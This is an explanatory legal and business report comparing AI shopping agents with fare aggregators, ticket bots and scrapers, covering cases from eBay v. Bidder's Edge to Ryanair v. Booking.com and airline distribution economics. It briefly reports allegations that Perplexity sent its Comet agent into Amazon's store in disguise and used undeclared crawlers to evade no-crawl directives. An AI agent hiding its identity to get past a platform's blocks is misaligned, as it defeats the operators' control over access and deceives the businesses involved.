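# What past fights over fare aggregators, ticket bots and sneaker bots suggest about AI agents' access to platforms

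## What is a fight over automated access, and why compare AI agents with older bots?

A fight over automated access begins when a company that sells goods, seats or tickets online (a platform) finds software on its site that searches or buys for someone else, and wants to block it or change the terms of its access. Airlines have fought fare aggregators, which gather many airlines' prices on one page. Ticket sellers have fought ticket bots and shops have fought sneaker bots, both of which buy scarce items faster than a person can. The newest software of this kind is the AI agent, a system built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks on a user's instruction, such as finding and buying a kettle.

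The companies involved already compare AI agents with older intermediaries. In late October 2025, Amazon's lawyer, Moez Kaba, told the AI company Perplexity to stop sending the agent in its Comet browser into Amazon's store in disguise (*Demand to Cease and Desist*, 2025). In a public statement, Amazon argued that software which offers to buy on a customer's behalf should operate openly and accept a business's decision whether to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants and online travel agencies do with airlines. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon made the same comparison when it blocked Meta's assistant Muse in September 2026.

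Perplexity rejects comparisons between AI agents and older bots. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Amazon Threatens Perplexity to Back Off from Its Shopping Site* quotes the company's reply that a user's agent has "exactly the same permissions you have" and is a different kind of thing from crawlers, scrapers and bots. If that is right, Amazon has no more say over whether a customer uses Comet than a shop has over whether a customer sends an assistant.

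Neither comparison fits very well. Amazon describes how travel works now but leaves out the lawsuits that came first. *Twenty Years of Web Scraping and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (Sellars, 2018) lists several scraping cases, including Southwest Airlines against FareChase and American Airlines against Travel Jungle. Perplexity is right about the mechanics. *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, from Educated Guesswork, explains that an agentic browser uses the same links, buttons and form fields as its user, so the site need not build anything for it. But using a human assistant does not usually involve a company whose terms let it collect the customer's passwords, payment methods and shopping history, as Perplexity's do, according to Kaba.

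### What each kind of software costs the platform

What a platform stands to lose depends on the job the software does.

Comparison services copy a platform's prices or listings and show them beside those of its rivals. The platform supplies the server capacity for the copying and loses control over how its offers appear. It may also lose shoppers who would have bought without looking elsewhere. But a comparison site can also send it customers, so a platform may welcome some of these services and sue others. The auction site eBay did both, as Judge Whyte recorded in *eBay, Inc. v. Bidder's Edge, Inc.* (2000).

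Resale bots buy scarce goods in bulk. In Ticketmaster's 2007 case against RMG Technologies, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California had evidence of more than 425,000 ticket requests in a single day. The seller still sells its tickets at the price it set, but it loses control over who gets them, and probably some goodwill among fans who find the seats sold out and then relisted for more. Congress passed the BOTS Act of 2016 specifically to address this practice.

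When a shopping agent places one customer's order, the store still sells to a real customer at its own price. The store may still object because it may lose the business around the sale, such as advertising. In a blog post quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025), Perplexity accuses Amazon of caring more about ads, sponsored results and upsells than about shoppers. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods* (2025) puts the advertising revenue at stake at tens of billions of dollars and notes that Amazon's own shopping assistant keeps a human looking at the page.

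Kaba wrote that Comet may fail to pick the best price or delivery method, that it does not let customers add an item to a delivery already on its way, and that its security weaknesses put their data at risk. He did not mention advertising. Both accounts could be true, since an agent that skips a sponsored listing may well also skip a useful notice next to it.

The categories also overlap. An agent looking for the cheapest kettle will check several shops, which is a comparison site's work done for one customer. In November 2024, according to Kaba, Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a handful of Amazon accounts it managed itself, which made returns awkward. In that role it looked much more like a middleman than an assistant. Comet, by contrast, logs in to the customer's own account.

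### Asking robots to stay out

The mildest step a platform can take is to ask robots not to fetch certain pages. It does this with robots.txt, a plain text file on its website that lists which automated visitors may fetch which pages. A robot obeys the file only if its programmer has written it to do so, as the programmers at the big search engines had in 2000, and other robots can fetch the pages anyway. Obeying the file is still voluntary. *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* describes a test by the web security company Cloudflare in which ChatGPT's crawler read the file and stopped.

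Terms of use go further because they are meant to form a contract. In a clickwrap agreement, the visitor clicks a button marked "I accept". In a browsewrap agreement, the site posts its terms behind a link and treats further browsing as consent. Browsewrap is harder to enforce because the site has to show that the visitor knew of the terms or had fair notice of them. A platform that can prove the visitor agreed to the terms and broke them may sue without having to prove hacking.

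It can be unclear whether a bot's operator agreed to the platform's terms. eBay's users clicked "I Accept" on terms that eventually prohibited robots, but Judge Whyte could not tell whether the ban was in force when the crawling began, or whether the crawler's owner had ever accepted it. AI agents raise this problem in a new form, because the customer has accepted the terms but the company that built the agent may not have. Amazon's pop-up against Muse, which Constantin quotes, refers to conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

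### Trespass, and the case of the auction crawler

If no contract binds the software's owner, a platform can turn to property law. Trespass to chattels is an old tort (a civil wrong) that covers interference with someone's movable property. Servers are movable property, and eBay v. Bidder's Edge is the standard example of the tort being applied to a website.

Bidder's Edge was a company of 22 people whose site let bidders search more than a hundred auction sites at once. About 69 percent of the items in its database came from eBay. In April 1999 eBay let it crawl the site for 90 days while the two companies negotiated a license, but they disagreed, mainly about how Bidder's Edge would search eBay. eBay wanted Bidder's Edge to query its site only when a Bidder's Edge user ran a search. Bidder's Edge wanted to crawl eBay repeatedly and keep its own copy, which made searches faster and let it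 alert users to new activity.

Bidder's Edge, an auction aggregator, stopped listing eBay's auctions when eBay asked, but started again in November 1999 after learning that other aggregators were carrying them. eBay blocked 169 IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on the internet. Bidder's Edge continued by sending its requests through a rotating set of proxy servers, which hid the requests' origin.

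Bidder's Edge admitted making 80,000 to 100,000 requests a day. It put its share of eBay's requests at no more than 1.11 percent, and eBay put it at up to 1.53 percent. eBay could not trace any outage, lost customer or extra cost to the crawling. It compared the crawler to an army of 100,000 robots marching into a shop every day to check prices. Whyte answered that for the comparison to hold, the robots would have to make up less than two percent of the customers and be invisible to the rest.

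He ruled for eBay all the same. Bidder's Edge was using part of eBay's capacity, however small, and had no legal right to do so. More importantly, if he let the crawling go on, other aggregators would do the same, and together they could slow the site or bring it down. In May 2000 he granted a preliminary injunction, an order that stops conduct while a case is undecided. It barred Bidder's Edge from using automated queries to copy eBay's auction database without written permission, but left it free to collect the same listings by other means.

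Three years later, the Supreme Court of California narrowed the tort in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). A former Intel engineer had sent six mass emails criticizing the company to as many as 35,000 staff addresses, and had switched computers to get around Intel's attempts to block him. The justices found no trespass, by four votes to three. The majority held that an electronic message is a trespass only if it damages the computer or impairs its functioning, and these emails had done neither. They read Whyte's order as resting on the threat that others would imitate the conduct, and said that his remark about using even a small amount of capacity would, on its own, misstate California law. Intel also could not count the staff time it had spent on blocking as an injury, because it would be circular to prove an injury by the effort spent preventing it.

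Trespass is therefore a weak claim against an agent on a single errand, which probably burdens the servers about as much as its user would. A similar point appears in the eBay record, in a June 1997 email exchange about legal risk between a correspondent and the co-founder of Bidder's Edge, which did not yet have a website. One of them saw a big difference between customers who check a site with a tool and a business that checks it again and again and distributes the results for profit. Perplexity now draws much the same distinction. But the imitation argument still applies, because millions of customers' agents, each opening dozens of pages, could add up to a load that a court would take seriously.

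### Copyright and database rights

Copyright matters less in these disputes than one might expect, because it protects original expression, and prices and departure times are facts. eBay brought a copyright claim against Bidder's Edge and dropped it. Bidder's Edge then argued that federal copyright law overrode eBay's trespass claim because it was essentially the same complaint. Judge Whyte disagreed, since eBay was objecting to the use of its machines and would have objected whatever Bidder's Edge did with the listings. Two months earlier, another federal judge in California had dismissed Ticketmaster's trespass claim against Tickets.com on the ground that copyright law overrode it.

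Since 1996, the European Union has given database makers a right separate from copyright. If they have invested substantially in collecting or checking data, they can stop others from extracting a substantial part of it, even if every entry is a bare fact. US law has no equivalent. Copyright and the database right are both more useful against a service that copies a whole catalog than against an agent that reads a few pages and buys one thing.

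### The anti-hacking statute

That leaves the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the US anti-hacking law of 1986, which carries criminal penalties and also allows private suits. Under the provision that platforms use against scrapers, the plaintiff must show that:

- the defendant intentionally accessed a computer;
- it did so "without authorization", or went beyond the authorization it had;
- it obtained information by doing so;
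- the computer was a "protected" one, which in practice means almost any machine on the internet.

To bring a civil suit, a platform must normally also show a loss of at least $5,000 within one year. Sellars found that plaintiffs almost always meet this requirement, because courts count the hours staff spend working out what a scraper did. The kind of spending that failed to support Intel's trespass claim can therefore support a federal hacking claim, and Kaba listed Amazon's costs of tracing Comet and building measures against it. The requirement may have become harder to meet since Sellars wrote. In 2021 the Supreme Court described the losses that count as technological harms, such as corrupted files, but Kaba relied on a 2022 district court ruling that investigation costs could still qualify.

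The harder element is authorization. Sellars reviewed 61 opinions on scraping and found that courts had first read the statute broadly, then narrowly, then broadly again once they accepted that a website could revoke a visitor's permission. In June 2021, the Supreme Court held in Van Buren v. United States that a police sergeant had not violated the CFAA when he took money to look up a license plate in a database he was allowed to use only for work. Kerr (2021), in *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren*, describes the test as one of gates. A person either can or cannot enter a system, or some part of it, and a bad reason for entering does not make permitted access a violation.

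The court did not settle what counts as a closed gate. One footnote suggests a password check, but another leaves open whether a contract or policy might be enough. Kerr expects lower courts to distinguish real barriers from speed bumps, and robots.txt looks like a speed bump. A cease-and-desist letter is harder to classify, and *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren*, an essay for the American Constitution Society, still lists its effect as uncertain.

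At least in the western states, it is fairly clear that collecting data from public pages is not access "without authorization" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, even if the site objects. hiQ Labs sold employers analyses of their workforces, which it built from public LinkedIn profiles. LinkedIn sent it a cease-and-desist letter, and hiQ went to court to keep its access. In *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corp.* (2022), the Ninth Circuit reasoned that "without authorization" makes no sense for a page that anyone can open without permission. LinkedIn's letter banned one visitor, but the pages remained public. The court decided only that hiQ had raised a serious question, which was enough to uphold its preliminary injunction.

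The legal position is close to the reverse when data sits behind a login. The same appeals court had ruled in 2016 against Power Ventures, a startup that let people manage several social networks through one page. Techdirt's *Appeals Court Says That Scraping Public Data Off A Website Does Not...* (2022) stresses that Facebook's users had willingly given Power their passwords. Power lost because it continued after Facebook had blocked it and told it to stop. The hiQ ruling helps a shopping agent that reads product pages, but an order usually goes through an account. The agent's maker then has to explain why the customer's permission should count for more than the permission of Power's users did.

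hiQ itself did not get to enjoy its victory. In November 2022, as the law firm Proskauer (2022) reported, the trial court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's User Agreement, both by scraping and through contractors who logged in to the site. A month later the parties settled. Under their *Stipulation and Proposed Consent Judgment* (2022), the court entered a $500,000 judgment against hiQ, which also accepted liability for trespass and, under the CFAA, for reaching password-protected pages through fake accounts. ZwillGen's *hiQ v. LinkedIn Wrapped Up* (2022) adds that hiQ had to delete the code, data and algorithms from its scraping, and that its concessions set no precedent, because the parties had agreed to them. The injunction made no express distinction between public and private pages. By then, Neuburger noted in *hiQ and LinkedIn Reach Settlement in Landmark Scraping Case* (2022),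 hiQ was already defunct.

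## Who won when airlines sued fare aggregators?

hiQ won on the anti-hacking statute for a while and then lost on its contract with LinkedIn. The airline cases have gone in much the same direction. Airlines often got the software off their sites, at least for a time, but mostly by enforcing their terms of use or by settling. When Ryanair took a hacking claim against Booking.com all the way to a jury, it turned out that it could not prove $5,000 in losses.

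### American Airlines v. FareChase

FareChase, a New York company, licensed software that copied schedules, seat availability and fares from airline websites. Its customers were corporate travel firms, and Business Travel News listed American Express, Worldspan and Sabre among them. The software copied "webfares" from American Airlines' site, AA.com. These were cheap fares that American did not generally release to travel agents. American repeatedly told FareChase to stop and then tried to block the software, but its masking feature kept American from telling which visitors to turn away. American sued in July 2002.

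In March 2003, Judge Donald Cosby of the Tarrant County District Court granted American Airlines a temporary injunction against FareChase (*American Airlines, Inc. vs. Farechase, Inc*, 2003). He found that FareChase was breaking AA.com's terms of use by taking its data for commercial purposes. He also found that FareChase was trespassing by deliberately interfering with American's computers, which used up capacity and raised costs. He did not give figures for the load or explain how FareChase had accepted the terms. He expected the load to grow because FareChase planned to license its software more widely and rivals would copy it. Judge Whyte had relied on the same argument in the eBay case.

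Much of the harm Cosby described was commercial, which helps to explain why Sabre joined the case on FareChase's side. Sabre was a global distribution system (GDS), a shared computer system through which airlines supply fares to travel agencies for a fee. American wanted to spend less on distribution, so its EveryFare program offered webfares to agencies that used cheaper channels. An agency that could get the webfares through FareChase had no reason to join EveryFare. Sabre licensed the FareChase software, so it could presumably offer agencies the webfares without charging American less. It was probably more concerned with protecting its fees than with any principle about public data.

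The injunction stopped FareChase from visiting AA.com by automated means without American's written consent. It also stopped FareChase from licensing any software "capable of accessing AA.com", which, read literally, covers an ordinary web browser. American had to post a $350,000 bond, and Cosby set a full trial for July.

FareChase's Krista Pappas called the order a setback and said that once airlines post fares publicly, consumers have a right to comparison tools. Scraping continued in corporate travel after the order. In the same week, Sabre's subsidiary GetThere announced a product that used AgentWare, a different scraping company. "We get to choose who uses our information and how," said Bill Brunger, Continental's head of distribution planning. He said his airline had stopped some scrapers and licensed others.

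### Southwest, from Outtask to Kiwi

Southwest next sued FareChase and Outtask, one of the companies that licensed FareChase's software. Outtask asked the court to dismiss the claims against it, which included computer fraud, misappropriation and breach of Southwest's use agreement (Sanders, 2004, *Southwest Airlines Co. v. Farechase, Inc*). Judge Sanders let the computer fraud claim go ahead. Southwest had told Outtask directly to stop, so it could argue that the access was unauthorized whether or not its posted terms formed a contract. This early ruling decided only that the claim deserved a hearing, and its reasoning would be hard to apply today to fares that anyone can look up. The Ninth Circuit rejected much the same argument when LinkedIn made it against hiQ.

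Southwest had more success with a contract claim. The airline did not assign seats at the time, so some passengers paid a company called BoardFirst to log in for them and secure an early boarding pass. A Texas judge held in 2007 that BoardFirst had agreed to Southwest's terms, even though the passengers had asked for its help. Among the older airline cases, this is probably the closest to an AI agent, because BoardFirst did an errand that its customers could have done themselves through their own bookings, rather than copying fares or reselling tickets.

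Southwest relied on the BoardFirst ruling when it sued Kiwi.com, an online travel agency, in 2021. Southwest does not let such agencies sell its flights without approval, and its terms ban scraping flight data for commercial purposes. It accused Kiwi of scraping its fares and reselling flights to 170,000 customers at a markup. Its complaint included contract, hacking and trademark claims, but it relied on contract alone when it asked for a preliminary injunction.

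Kiwi replied that it had never agreed to the terms. According to *TOS Supports Injunction Against Web Scraping*, a post on Eric Goldman's law blog, the judge rejected this because Kiwi had bought many tickets through Southwest's own site, where the terms appear next to the purchase button, and Southwest had sent it several cease-and-desist letters. Kiwi also argued that hiQ's early victory had changed the law, but the Supreme Court had just told the Ninth Circuit to reconsider the hiQ ruling in light of Van Buren, and the Ninth Circuit had not yet reaffirmed it.

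To get the injunction, Southwest also had to show harm that money could not easily repair. It said it could not communicate directly with passengers who booked through Kiwi. Kiwi also charged fees for things Southwest provided free, and encouraged "hidden city" bookings, in which a passenger buys a connecting ticket and gets off at the connecting airport because that is cheaper than a direct ticket there. The judge accepted that this damaged Southwest's reputation and customer relationships, and granted the injunction in September 2021. The companies later agreed to a permanent one. Kiwi therefore stopped selling Southwest tickets, but no appeals court examined whether clicking a purchase button and receiving a few letters are enough to bind a company to terms it disputes.

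### Ryanair v. Booking.com

Ryanair's case against Booking.com is the fullest test so far of hacking law against a travel intermediary. Ryanair sued Booking Holdings and four of its companies, Booking.com, Priceline, Agoda and Kayak, in Delaware in September 2020. According to *Ryanair v. Booking CFAA Trial Ends with Strangest Possible Outcome*, Ryanair had to use the CFAA, the US hacking law, because it could not rely on its terms of use to stop the scraping.

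Booking.com offered Ryanair flights through a vendor, Etraveli, instead of booking them on Ryanair's website itself. Judge William Bryson held in 2022 that a company can break the anti-hacking law through someone else if it directs, encourages or induces the access. Proskauer noted that this matters well beyond travel, since many companies pay others to do their scraping.

*Ryanair DAC v. Booking.com B.V.* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, covers the rest of the case. Anyone could search Ryanair's flights, but buyers had to log in to a myRyanair account to pay. Ryanair also ran a program called Shield, which looked for bots at four points in the booking process. The check just before payment had to be quick to avoid keeping real customers waiting, so some bots got through. A more thorough check after payment added the bots it caught to a block list. A Ryanair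 data scientist testified that over 99 percent of the purchases Shield blocked came from bots that online travel agencies controlled.

Before the trial, Bryson ruled that the CFAA did not cover the pages of the website that anyone could open, whatever Ryanair wrote in its letters. The payment page was different because the account system let some people in and kept others out. The defendants could be liable if they went past the login after Ryanair had told them to stop. The press-freedom group RCFP points out that this reading of the law is broad, since any member of the public could get an account for free.

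Bryson nevertheless threw out the claim that platforms usually bring against scrapers, which requires the defendant to have obtained information. The payment page contained only information the buyer had typed in, such as a card number. The same reasoning could help an AI agent that only fills in its user's payment details, though most accounts also hold past orders and saved addresses. Ryanair's remaining claims rested on provisions about fraud and damage to computers.

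In July 2024 the jury found that Booking.com had induced Etraveli to enter myRyanair without authorization, and with intent to defraud. It rejected Ryanair's conspiracy claim and all of Booking.com's remaining counterclaims. It awarded Ryanair $5,000, the minimum loss required for a civil CFAA suit. McCarthy, in *Court Overturns a Bad Jury Verdict Against Scraping*, thinks the instructions on what counts as a loss confused the jurors.

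Bryson overturned the verdict in January 2025. Ryanair had claimed about $177,000 in losses over one year, and he examined each of the four items that made up the claim.

| Cost | Ryanair's claim | Most the evidence supported | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online identity checks on customers | $9,912 | $0 | Customers paid for the checks |
| Customer service staff | $112,000 | $0 | Nobody could say how much of the work concerned false customer data |
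| Servers for Shield | $5,361.67 | $2,457.72 | Ryanair had no cost figures for the first half of the year |
| Fees for its booking database | $49,234 | $0 | Ryanair paid the same fee however a customer booked |

The $2,457.72 is the product of three figures: the $109,719.68 that Shield's servers cost over the six months for which Ryanair had data, the roughly 80 percent of that spent on the payment stage, and Booking.com's 2.8 percent share of bookings made through online travel agencies. Ryanair wanted to fill in the missing months with figures from the following year, but Bryson called that speculation because Booking.com had sold many more flights by then. Booking.com calculated that even using the later daily rate for those months would have brought the total to $4,886.22, still just short of the threshold.

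Ryanair's claim that Booking.com had harmed its customer service was plausible but poorly documented. Ten test bookings on Booking.com all reached Ryanair with the wrong email address and payment card. Ryanair said that such errors made it harder to send refunds and warn passengers of changes, and Bryson accepted that false data harms a computer system. But the staff who logged complaints had not recorded which travel agency each one concerned. Ryanair's chief marketing officer could point to only two chat transcripts that showed Booking.com customers having trouble with refunds.

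To keep the fraud verdict, Ryanair also had to show that Booking.com had gained at least $5,000 from using myRyanair. It offered evidence of its own profit per passenger, which did not show what Booking.com had made. Booking.com's director of flights testified that the company lost money on every Ryanair flight it sold.

Other parts of the opinion favor platforms. Bryson held that the CFAA could cover a dispute between an Irish airline and a Dutch travel agency over computers in Europe, because Ryanair's site sold about five million flights to US customers in 2023. He also thought the jury could reasonably blame Booking.com for part of an incident in October 2023. Blank payment requests had arrived at up to 60,000 an hour, and Ryanair lost its currency conversion for two hours. Ryanair had linked more than 5,000 of the requests to Booking.com through one shared IP address. A platform with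 better financial records might therefore win on similar facts.

But a platform has to measure its losses separately for each defendant. Booking.com sold more than half a million Ryanair flights in the year, yet its share of the cost of Shield was still under $5,000. An AI company whose agents place a few thousand orders would be even harder to sue for its share of a general bot defense. The platform would do better to record what it spent on tracing and blocking that company's agents.

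McCarthy objects that Bryson let too much count as a loss. The jury instructions allowed a company to claim the cost of responding to a technological harm even if no such harm had occurred. He thinks this contradicts Van Buren and lets a platform create a loss by investigating. He estimates the two sides' legal fees at many millions of dollars. He thinks Ryanair really wanted a worldwide injunction to stop Booking.com and its affiliates from reselling its flights. Bryson denied the injunction as moot after overturning the verdict.

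### The appeal and the Third Circuit's narrow reading

Ryanair appealed to the Third Circuit, where PacerMonitor lists the case from March 2025 as No. 25-1374. Several groups filed briefs supporting Booking.com that July, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group (Crocker and Walsh, 2025, *Brief of Amicus Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation*), and the Travel Technology Association, a trade group. According to ch-aviation, the association wanted the judges to uphold the result on a stronger basis than Ryanair's bookkeeping, by holding that the CFAA covers only hacking and that Booking.com had bypassed no technological barrier.

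The Third Circuit did not decide the appeal. On August 26, 2025, Ryanair and Booking Holdings (2025) announced a partnership to sell Ryanair flights on Booking's sites. Ryanair said the deal ended all open litigation, according to a Reuters report on Stockopedia. The Law Society Gazette's *Ryanair agrees deal with Booking.com owner* (2025), citing the Irish Independent, reported that the companies had agreed to drop the appeal. Bryson's judgment therefore stands, but it does not bind other judges because it is a trial court's decision.

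On the same day, the Third Circuit ruled in another CFAA case, NRA Group v. Durenleau. It held that employees with legitimate access to their employer's systems had not violated the statute by breaking workplace computer-use policies, because there was no "evidence of code-based hacking" (quoted in Sidley's *Van Buren in Action*, 2025). Proskauer reports that the court made minor changes to the opinion that October and declined to rehear the case.

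That ruling would probably have made Ryanair's appeal harder, because Ryanair relied partly on cease-and-desist letters, which are not code. But Etraveli was an outsider, not an employee with permission to use the system, and Ryanair could have pointed to Shield, which is code and which half a million bookings evidently got past. The judges would have had to decide whether getting past a bot detector is hacking or filling in a form open to anyone with a free account. The question matters a great deal for AI agents, because shops use bot detectors against them too.

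### Award seats, mileage apps and hidden cities

Some newer suits concern services that help passengers use what an airline already offers them. In January 2022, American sued The Points Guy, a travel-rewards site, over an app that showed members their frequent-flyer miles. Members gave the app their passwords, and it logged in to their accounts. Like BoardFirst and Power Ventures, the app had the customer's permission but not the platform's.

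In October 2023, Air Canada sued Localhost in Delaware. Localhost runs Seats.aero, a search engine that collects data on seats travelers can book with points. Air Canada accuses Localhost of getting around technical barriers, breaking the website's terms and slowing the site down. It also alleges "API scraping", meaning that Localhost imitated authorized requests to the interface through which Air Canada's own systems exchange data. Proof of a slowdown and what it cost would help Air Canada's case. Ryanair, by contrast, agreed before its trial not to bring evidence of slowdowns, apart from the disputed October 2023 incident.

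American's case against Skiplagged, a site that finds hidden-city fares, produced much more money than any of the contract or hacking rulings. In October 2024 a Texas jury awarded American $9.4 million for infringement of the copyright in its logo, which Skiplagged had displayed beside the fares. The verdict gives comparison sites reason to be careful about how they present an airline's flights, but it has little to do with whether they may look up the fares. An AI agent can book a ticket for its user without copying a logo.

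### Europe

The most important European ruling also came from a Ryanair case. PR Aviation ran a Dutch website that compared budget airlines' fares and took a commission on bookings. It got its Ryanair data from the airline's site, where visitors had to tick a box accepting terms that banned automated extraction for commercial purposes.

PR Aviation argued that Ryanair's terms could not override EU database law. The EU's Database Directive gives lawful users of a protected database some rights that no contract can remove, such as the right to extract insubstantial parts. In January 2015 the EU Court of Justice held that those rights apply only to databases that the directive protects. If Ryanair's flight data qualified for neither copyright nor the separate database right, the directive did not limit what Ryanair could put in its terms. Whether the contract was valid would depend on national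 law.

As a result, oddly, a company whose database has no legal protection can restrict its visitors more tightly by contract than a company whose database is protected. The ruling still helped airlines, because they no longer had to prove a substantial investment in their fare data before enforcing a ban on scraping. They still had to show that the scraper had accepted the ban.

Ryanair is still suing in Europe. Travel Extra reported that eDreams was the last online travel agency in dispute with it by the time of the Booking deal. In July 2026 the Irish High Court rejected eDreams's argument that Irish courts had no jurisdiction, so the case over scraping can proceed, according to *Ryanair wins jurisdictional case against Edreams in High Court* (Corry, 2026). eDreams had already given the court a permanent undertaking not to use Travel Agent Direct, Ryanair's platform for travel agents,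 but the case over Ryanair's public website is undecided.

### Has contract worked better than hacking law?

Contract claims have on the whole served airlines better than hacking claims, mainly because of what counts as harm. Southwest got its injunction because Kiwi had come between it and its passengers. Ryanair complained of much the same thing under the CFAA, the federal hacking law, but that law counts a cost only if it responds to a technological harm, so most of what Ryanair spent on angry customers didn't count. Contract can also cover pages that anyone may open, where hacking claims have become weak. Courts have kept narrowing hacking claims, most recently in August 2026, when the Ninth Circuit took a narrow, technical view of the CFAA in Amazon's case against Perplexity (Crocker, 2026, *Appeals Court Agrees with EFF that Building a Web Browser Doesn’t Violate*).

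The airlines' contract victories in US courts were narrow, however. FareChase, BoardFirst and Kiwi all lost in Texas, where American Airlines and Southwest have their headquarters. Cosby's order against FareChase was temporary and also relied on trespass, and Kiwi agreed to the permanent injunction against it. Airlines also have to sue in a court with jurisdiction over the other company. In 2015, a judge dismissed United's suit against Skiplagged over hidden-city fares for lack of personal jurisdiction.

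American's largest award against Skiplagged was for copyright infringement, which also suggests that contract was not the airlines' strongest claim. Ryanair's earlier hacking suit against Expedia, filed in Washington State alongside a case in Ireland, suggests the same. In 2018 a judge there let the CFAA claim go ahead, even though Ryanair was a foreign company. The two companies settled after more than two years of litigation, without saying whether either had paid the other. Skift's *Ryanair and Expedia Settle Screen-Scraping Lawsuits on 2 Continents* reported that Ryanair's flights had disappeared from Expedia's websites, so Ryanair got what it wanted without having to prove a loss to a jury.

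## How did airlines and travel agencies come to terms?

Most of the airlines suing scrapers were also paying other companies to sell their seats. Those deals settled questions that the scraping lawsuits mostly left open, such as who controls the displayed price and who gets the passenger's email address.

Even American Airlines and FareChase settled their lawsuit in June 2003, a month before the trial, and FareChase dropped its appeal. The terms do not appear to be public, so it is unclear whether FareChase got a license or stopped using AA.com. Yahoo bought FareChase the following year.

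### Who pays whom when an agency sells a seat

When a travel agent searches a global distribution system (GDS) such as Sabre, the system puts together matching flights from the fares, schedules and seat availability that many airlines supply. The agent picks one, and the GDS sends the booking to the airline and gives the agency a record for invoices and later changes.

The airline receives the fare and pays the GDS a fee for each flight the passenger takes. The GDS keeps part of that fee and gives the rest to the agency as an incentive payment. Judge Leonard Stark described these payments in *United States of America v. Sabre Corp* (2020), on FindLaw, a case about Sabre's plan to buy Farelogix, whose software let airlines bypass the GDSs.

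Stark found that about 40 percent of airline bookings came through agencies, and that 95 percent of those went through a GDS. Most agencies use only one GDS in a given region, so an airline that wants to reach all agencies has to deal with Sabre, Amadeus and Travelport. The Department of Justice made the same point in 1996, in comments that US Airways (2016) quoted in its antitrust complaint against Sabre. Because airlines pay for the GDS but agencies choose which one to use, GDSs compete mainly by paying agencies. Sabre paid them more than $1.2 billion between 2006 and 2012, according to Mondaq.

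Sabre's *Form 8-K* (2026) gives an average booking fee of $6.07 for 2025. This is roughly what an airline pays per segment, but the average also covers hotel and car bookings. At that rate, a nonstop return trip, which has two segments, would cost the airline $12.14.

The airline could instead use a "direct connect", which linked it to the agency without a GDS. Sabre's own economist, Kevin Murphy, put the price of Farelogix's version at roughly a tenth of Sabre's fee. But two of the largest business travel agencies, CWT and BCD Travel, estimated that a direct connect would add about $15 to their costs per booking, partly because their staff could not change these bookings themselves.

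| | Nonstop return (2 segments) | Return with one connection each way (4 segments) |
|---|---|---|
| Airline's fee through Sabre | $12.14 | $24.28 |
| Airline's fee through a direct connect | $1.21 | $2.43 |
| Airline's saving | $10.93 | $21.85 |
| Agency's extra cost | $15.00 | $15.00 |
| Left over if the airline covers that cost | −$4.07 | $6.85 |

The agency would also lose its incentive payment, so even the longer trip may not leave enough money to satisfy both sides. These figures mix 2020 estimates with 2025 fees, and the $15 comes from agencies that earn money from GDSs and have reason to defend them. An online agency probably has lower handling costs. Fees vary a lot between airlines. Southwest paid Sabre only $1.35 a segment in 2010, according to testimony reported by The Company Dime.

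### The rules on airline-owned systems, 1984 to 2004

Airlines owned the first of these systems. American built Sabre and United built Apollo, and from 1976 both put terminals in travel agencies. Busy agents tended to book from the first screen, so an owner could win passengers by listing its own flights first, even when a rival had a better flight. It could also charge rivals more and study their bookings.

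In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated US airlines, adopted rules against these practices. An airline-owned system could no longer rank flights by airline in its main display. It had to charge all participating airlines equal fees, and if it sold booking data to one, it had to offer the data to the others. The Department of Transportation inherited the rules and in 1992 tightened them. Airlines that owned systems then had to give rivals equally good booking functions and join competing systems, so that they could not withhold fares from those systems.

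The rules did more to limit bias than to limit prices. They stopped a system from overcharging one rival but did not cap the fee. They also made it hard for an airline to negotiate a discount, because the system would have had to offer the same discount to everyone.

By 2003 the US airlines had sold their stakes in the systems. The Department reasoned that a system without an airline owner had less reason to favor one airline over another, and that airlines could now sell through their own websites. It let most of the rules expire at the end of January 2004, and the remaining bans, including the one on biased display, expired that July. From then on, an airline could withhold fares from a GDS to get a better price, and a GDS could move that airline down the screen in response.

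### American's fight over direct connect

Some airlines had started to use that leverage by 2006, when they got lower fees in contract talks by pointing to Farelogix and other new companies that could replace a GDS. According to Travel Weekly's *Other GDSs likely to take cues from Sabres AA settlement*, agencies paid for part of the reduction through an 80-cent "full-content" fee in their new contracts, which lowered what they received from the GDSs.

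In 2010 American Airlines pressed online travel agencies to get its fares through a direct connection to the airline. Orbitz, which Travelport partly owned, refused, and American withdrew its flights from the site that December. Expedia sided with Orbitz and dropped American on January 1, 2011.

American claimed that Sabre also retaliated by doubling its fees, suppressing American's flight data and organizing a boycott, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *AMRs American Airlines Settles Litigation with Sabre*. American, which had built Sabre and spun it off in 2000, was now complaining of the kind of treatment that its rivals had complained of before 1984.

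American's flights returned to Expedia in April 2011. They returned to Orbitz in June, after an Illinois court ordered American to restore them. American and Sabre settled their dispute in October 2012, during a jury trial. They renewed their distribution agreement, and American kept its direct connect program, according to their joint statement. The settlement cost Sabre $222 million, according to a Sabre stock market filing cited in Skift's *American Airlines Antitrust Settlement Cost Sabre $222 Million*. American's federal suit against Travelport and Orbitz continued.

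Direct connect was probably worth more to American as a threat than as a sales channel. In an expert report quoted by the Department of Justice, Murphy wrote that the threat had helped American win the lowest booking fee of any major US airline in one round of talks. By 2020, only about a tenth of American's bookings through online agencies used its Farelogix connection, and ticket volumes from its direct connects had been falling since 2016.

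US Airways won much less in court. It objected to clauses in Sabre's contract that barred it from steering agents to a direct connect or charging them more for using Sabre, as Hausfeld describes. A jury awarded it $15 million, but an appeals court sent the case back. US Airways had merged into American by the time a second jury awarded one dollar, according to Skift's *American Airlines Wins Just $1 From Sabre in 11-Year-Old Antitrust Case*.

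### Surcharges and a new data standard

In September 2015, Lufthansa began charging openly for GDS bookings, adding €16, about $18, to each ticket. According to JD Supra, the airline said it lost that much on each GDS sale. Tickets bought on its website or through a direct connect were exempt. British Airways and Air France-KLM later introduced their own surcharges.

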